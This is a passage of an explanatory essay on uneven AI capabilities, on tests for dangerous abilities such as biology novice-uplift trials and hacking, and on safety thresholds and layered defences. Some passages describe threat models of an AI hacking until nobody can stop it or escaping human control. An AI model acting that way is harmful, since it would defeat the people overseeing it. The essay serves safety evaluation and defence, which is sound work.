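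AI could speed up work on its remaining weaknesses even without good research taste. If it did all the routine work, human researchers could spend their time on the problems it couldn't solve. That would help most with weaknesses that have lasted for lack of researchers.

But to fix a weak ability, researchers need to know whether a change has improved it. Computers can check how fast a program runs or whether a mathematical proof is correct thousands of times a day. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could speed itself up without speeding up the broad ones as much. AI might then become extremely good at programming and mathematics but improve slowly at work that is hard to check, which would make it even more jagged.

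In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic asked AI agents to find out how well a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so they hadn't fully solved the problem despite their high score.

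Developers can sometimes create a test for an ability that seems hard to measure. Anthropic's study of wrong turns, for example, used the end of each session to judge earlier decisions. Companies could collect many more such cases and train models on them, so judgement about a few hours of research may improve quickly. The AI reviews in the shadow evaluation could also provide a training signal, since they found many of the same faults as the experts.

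This approach takes longer when the outcome takes years to appear, as in Toner's example of business strategy. Researchers with an automated laboratory could try a thousand strategies at once, but they would still have to wait to learn which had worked. Simulations would give faster answers if the researchers already understood business well enough to build accurate ones.

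## Which dangers could appear this way, and would tests show them in advance?

The overhang argument applies to harmful work as much as to useful work. An AI might be able to help someone attack a business even if its abilities are too uneven to run one. If a single weak spot keeps an AI from carrying out a dangerous task, fixing that weak spot could quickly make the AI able to do it, and people who had judged the AI by its failures would have little warning.

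### Does a dangerous AI have to be general?

Yampolskiy concludes that an AI can be dangerous even if it is better than people in only "a few strategic domains", but he doesn't say which. Some writers on AI risk call such strengths "crucial capabilities". One example is an AI that is poor at most things but so good at hacking that its first break-ins lead to others, until nobody can stop it. People watching only for a superintelligence could overlook such an AI.

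Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) worry that AI with expert skills in hacking or virology would let small groups do damage that once took a great power. They also consider abilities that could give one country a sudden military advantage, such as finding an enemy's nuclear submarines. An AI that could do this might upset the balance between nuclear powers even if it was very poor at unrelated work such as accounting.

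A navy with such an AI would do everything else itself. An AI's weak spots therefore limit the danger more or less depending on who is using it. An AI acting alone needs every ability the task requires, but a person needs help only with the abilities they lack. The same model could be harmless by itself, slightly useful to a novice, and able to give a team of specialists the ability they were missing.

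Morris and colleagues argue that catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill. Planning a biological attack, for example, would require reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. A very jagged AI may keep needing people to fill its gaps, which makes it less likely to escape their control. On this view, a rise in the AI's general ability is an important warning sign. But they also describe a "Golem Problem", in which an AI with a superhuman skill could cause an accident because it has too little common sense to use that skill safely.

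A real attack also takes money, equipment, patience and often other people's cooperation, and a failure in any of these can end it. This is real protection, but it is weaker than the same obstacles would be in business. No firm would use an AI that ruins 99 jobs out of 100. But if 200 groups each had an independent 1% chance of carrying out an attack, the chance that at least one would succeed is

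1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The numbers are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, because police who catch one group learn to recognise the next. Still, an AI that succeeds too rarely to have commercial value could be dangerous.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, researchers have tested how much AI helps people who lack practical skills. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But answering questions is much easier than working in a laboratory, and nobody yet knew how far a novice could get with a model's advice.

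*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Nobody taught the participants techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

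The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned it for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.24 to 2.62 times.

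AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% of people grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The benefit may have been small because the AI could explain what to do but the novices lacked the physical skill to do it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone than by reading instructions.

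But the AI also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the hands-on work. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly because their requests included the right items. Their notebooks showed that only 33 had used the right materials in their last attempt, and only 29 of those had also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than the 12 in 56 (21%) implied by the original count.

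This suggests that the trial had at least two weak spots, the novices' practical skill and the models' own mistakes. Better advice might not have doubled the number of successes, though, because the 29 people who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

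People disagree about how long a lack of practical skill would remain a barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people treat very different skills as equally hard to learn. They say novices can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, but need years of experience to diagnose an undocumented failure. The trial partly supports them, because far more people grew cells without AI than the researchers had expected. Basic techniques may be easy to learn, but most novices needed more than that, since about 93% of the group without AI failed to complete the central tasks after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

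The trial is weak evidence about people who are better at using AI. Participants had four hours of training in using it, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. More practice might help, although participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that on biology tasks done entirely on computers, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

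The trial also provides little evidence about how much AI could help trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that the novices lacked. These biologists might be able to use more of a model's knowledge, or might need less of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely. That benefit is well above the 2.62-fold upper limit for mid-2025 models.

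### Why a test can read zero until the last ability arrives

A test that counts only complete successes can't distinguish an AI that fails at everything from one that fails at a single step. For example, two AIs might each get one essential step right only once in 1,000 tries, while the first gets everything else right 10% of the time and the second 90% of the time. In a test of 20 attempts, both will almost certainly score zero. If developers then raise the success rate on the weak step to 90%, the first AI completes the task 9% of the time and the second 81% of the time.

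The table shows what the test would reveal about the second AI as its weak step improved.

| Success at the weak step | Success at the whole task | Chance that all 20 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 98% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 83% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 40% |
| 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 90% | 81% | Almost zero |

The weak step's success rate can rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and the test score will probably still be zero. If the step then improves quickly, its success rate could go from 1% to 90% between one test and the next.

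If an AI fails a task 20 times in a row, testers can only rule out a success rate above about 14%, with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1%, they would need 299 failures in a row, and even a 1% success rate might be too high for a catastrophic attack.

Morris and colleagues mention a related dispute over whether certain abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. Some researchers reported that they do, and others replied that all-or-nothing scoring had created that impression. If the critics are right, a finer score would have shown the abilities growing beforehand. Finer scores would make a jump easier to predict, but the jump could still do harm, because many attacks do little damage unless every step works.

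### Finding an ability that something else is blocking

The simplest improvement is to score each step of a task, as AISI does in its simulated network attack. Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them, even though slightly fewer of its members completed the central tasks. The 22 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a later step has also passed the earlier ones. But they show signs that the AI helped, which the main result missed.

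Step scores can mislead if testers define a step badly. The trial did this when it counted people as successful for including the right materials in a longer request. Step scores also show little about the steps after one that most attempts fail. If 100 attempts reach the fifth of ten steps and only two get past it, testers have at most two attempts to judge the last five steps by.

When a missing step blocks a task, testers can supply that step and measure the rest. In the biology task, they could give a random half of the participants the right materials and method. If the 41% success rate applied to everyone, about 25 out of 60 people would then succeed, compared with the 12 who actually did. Testers would then know that a model that gave better advice could soon double the number of successes, even if current models still gave bad advice.

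The trial already worked this way to some extent, because it provided a laboratory and materials that a real novice would have to obtain. The participants also did the tasks separately rather than as one project. So even a high success rate wouldn't have shown that they could manage the whole process outside the trial.

This kind of test depends on guessing which weakness developers will fix next. It can also make the danger look closer than it is if testers supply perfect help and the eventual fix is only mediocre. And if people still fail after receiving the missing step, a later step may contain another weak spot.

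Another approach is to let an expert help whenever the AI gets stuck and count how much help it needs, as researchers at Google DeepMind did in 2024. One way to count is in bits of information. An expert who picks the best of eight suggestions from the AI supplies three bits, because 2³ = 8. If the AI would otherwise have picked among the suggestions at random, and everything else goes well, then needing b bits of help corresponds to an unaided success rate of

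2^(−b)

An AI that needs 12 bits of help would succeed without it once in 4,096 attempts, one that needs nine bits once in 512, and one that needs six bits once in 64. All three would probably score zero in 20 unaided attempts, but the amount of help they need would show steady progress.

The count depends on the expert, who may give away more than intended through the wording of a hint. If none of the AI's suggestions is good, the expert has to write the answer, which is a much larger contribution than choosing one. Even a few bits can be hard to get outside the test, because a user may not know any expert who could give the AI a single yes or no.

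All these tests can underestimate an AI unless testers first work hard to draw out its best performance. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, a harness with a better memory added 36 points to GPT-6 Astra's score at maximum effort. Suppose a safety team considers a model dangerous if it scores 70% or more on some test, and the model scores 40% with a basic harness. A gain as large as Astra's would take it to 76%.

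Elicitation can prove that a model has an ability but can't rule one out, because someone may later find a better technique. METR points out that outside developers could take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Strong elicitation can also overstate the danger from novices, who may never get results as good as a team of engineers would.

Trials with people measure what users achieve, but they are slow. According to METR's account, written by one of the organisers, the biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. AI companies released four new leading models during the trial. The paper appeared about six months after the last session. With time horizons doubling every four months, models could by then do tasks almost three times as long. METR therefore suggests running such trials regularly, perhaps twice a year, and using quicker tests on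 each new model in between.

These trials also need many participants when success is rare. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI and 13.2% succeed with it, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would make it more than three times the size of the 2025 trial. Each trial also covers only one kind of user. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new.

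### How safety thresholds treat partial ability

According to Morris and colleagues, leading AI companies use their safety frameworks to look for sharp rises in dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. A company with such a framework has to decide whether to act when a model has some of the abilities an attack requires or wait until it has them all.

Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news article, describes how Anthropic made this decision for Claude Opus 4. In a test, people had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its usual protections. Those who used Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes.

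Carrying out such a plan would also take practical knowledge, materials and persistence, which the test didn't measure. Anthropic still switched on its AI Safety Level 3 protections, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. These include automatic systems that check requests and answers and can block harmful information. Anthropic therefore acted on evidence of a partial ability, before anyone had shown that a novice could complete the whole task.

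A company could instead wait for proof that its model helps before adding protections. In the biology trial, which included Opus 4, the range for AI's effect on the central tasks was 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes 1, which means no effect, so a company waiting for proof would add no protections. A company that acts unless it can rule out a doubling would add them, because the range also includes 2.

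The two rules also give companies different incentives. A company that has to act only on proof of danger can carry on as before after a small, inconclusive study, while one that has to rule out the danger needs a large study before it can relax its protections. One drawback of the cautious rule is that safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. METR expects this to matter more as AI becomes more useful to scientists.

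METR explains that companies could once argue that their models weren't dangerous by pointing to biology tests on which the models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, so the scores no longer help rule out danger. They don't prove that a model is dangerous either, since the novices in the trial gained little from models with excellent scores.

Morris and colleagues recommend tracking a model's general level of ability as well as its greatest strengths. The number of remaining weak spots also matters for the overhang argument. If an attack requires three abilities, one AI might score 95, 90 and 5 on them, and another might score 50 on each. The first AI needs only one repair, so it could very quickly become the more dangerous of the two, even though the second would seem far more dangerous to testers who looked only at the weakest ability. To anticipate this,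 testers would have to list the abilities each kind of attack requires and estimate how soon the missing ones might arrive.

Companies also need time to build safeguards. METR thinks recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and it advises companies to build safeguards before a test shows they need them. If safeguards take six months to build and a dangerous ability doubles every four months, a company has to start when the ability is at about 35% of the dangerous level. That works only if the ability grows steadily. If one repair could release the dangerous ability all at once, the company would have to start as soon as most of the other abilities it depends on were in place.

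METR accepts that a company may sometimes release a model and strengthen its safeguards later, if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the release can be reversed. A developer can't reverse the release of a model that people have downloaded. Someone might later make the model dangerous by building the memory or tool it lacked, without changing the model itself.

### Strengthening defences early

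Toner argues that uneven progress makes it more urgent to develop protective uses of AI, such as biodefence, cyberdefence and research on AI safety. If AI improved evenly, people could reasonably wait for better models before putting much effort into these uses, but uneven progress might leave AI weak at the work defenders need. She wants people to make that effort now, in the hope that defensive work becomes one of AI's strengths.

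Her advice makes sense only if early effort can influence which abilities develop first. Shu and Wei's theory suggests that it can, but nobody has tested their prediction. More encouragingly, AI companies made rapid progress in mathematics after they concentrated on it, though a proof is easier to check than a plan for stopping an epidemic.

Morris and colleagues give the example of an unexpected improvement in AI's ability to find software flaws, which could threaten power grids or banks before anyone had protected them. They suggest watching which abilities are improving fastest and strengthening the most exposed services first.

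Defenders can have a capability overhang too. Suppose an AI finds 100 flaws a week in a bank's software, but the bank's staff can repair only ten. After ten weeks, the bank knows about 900 unrepaired flaws, and an attacker may need only one of them. Finding flaws faster wouldn't help the bank much, but an AI that could write and test repairs would let the bank fix the flaws it already knows about.

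The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. It will use AI to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and work to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

RAND warns in the same article that no single safeguard can prevent misuse, and recommends several layers, including restricted access to AI, screening of orders for materials, and detection of misuse. If four independent layers each stop 70% of attempts, fewer than 1% get through all four. Real layers can fail together, though, for example if they all rely on the same incomplete list of threats. Controls on materials are especially useful against a capability overhang, because an AI that suddenly gets better at planning still can't supply materials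 that sellers refuse to provide.
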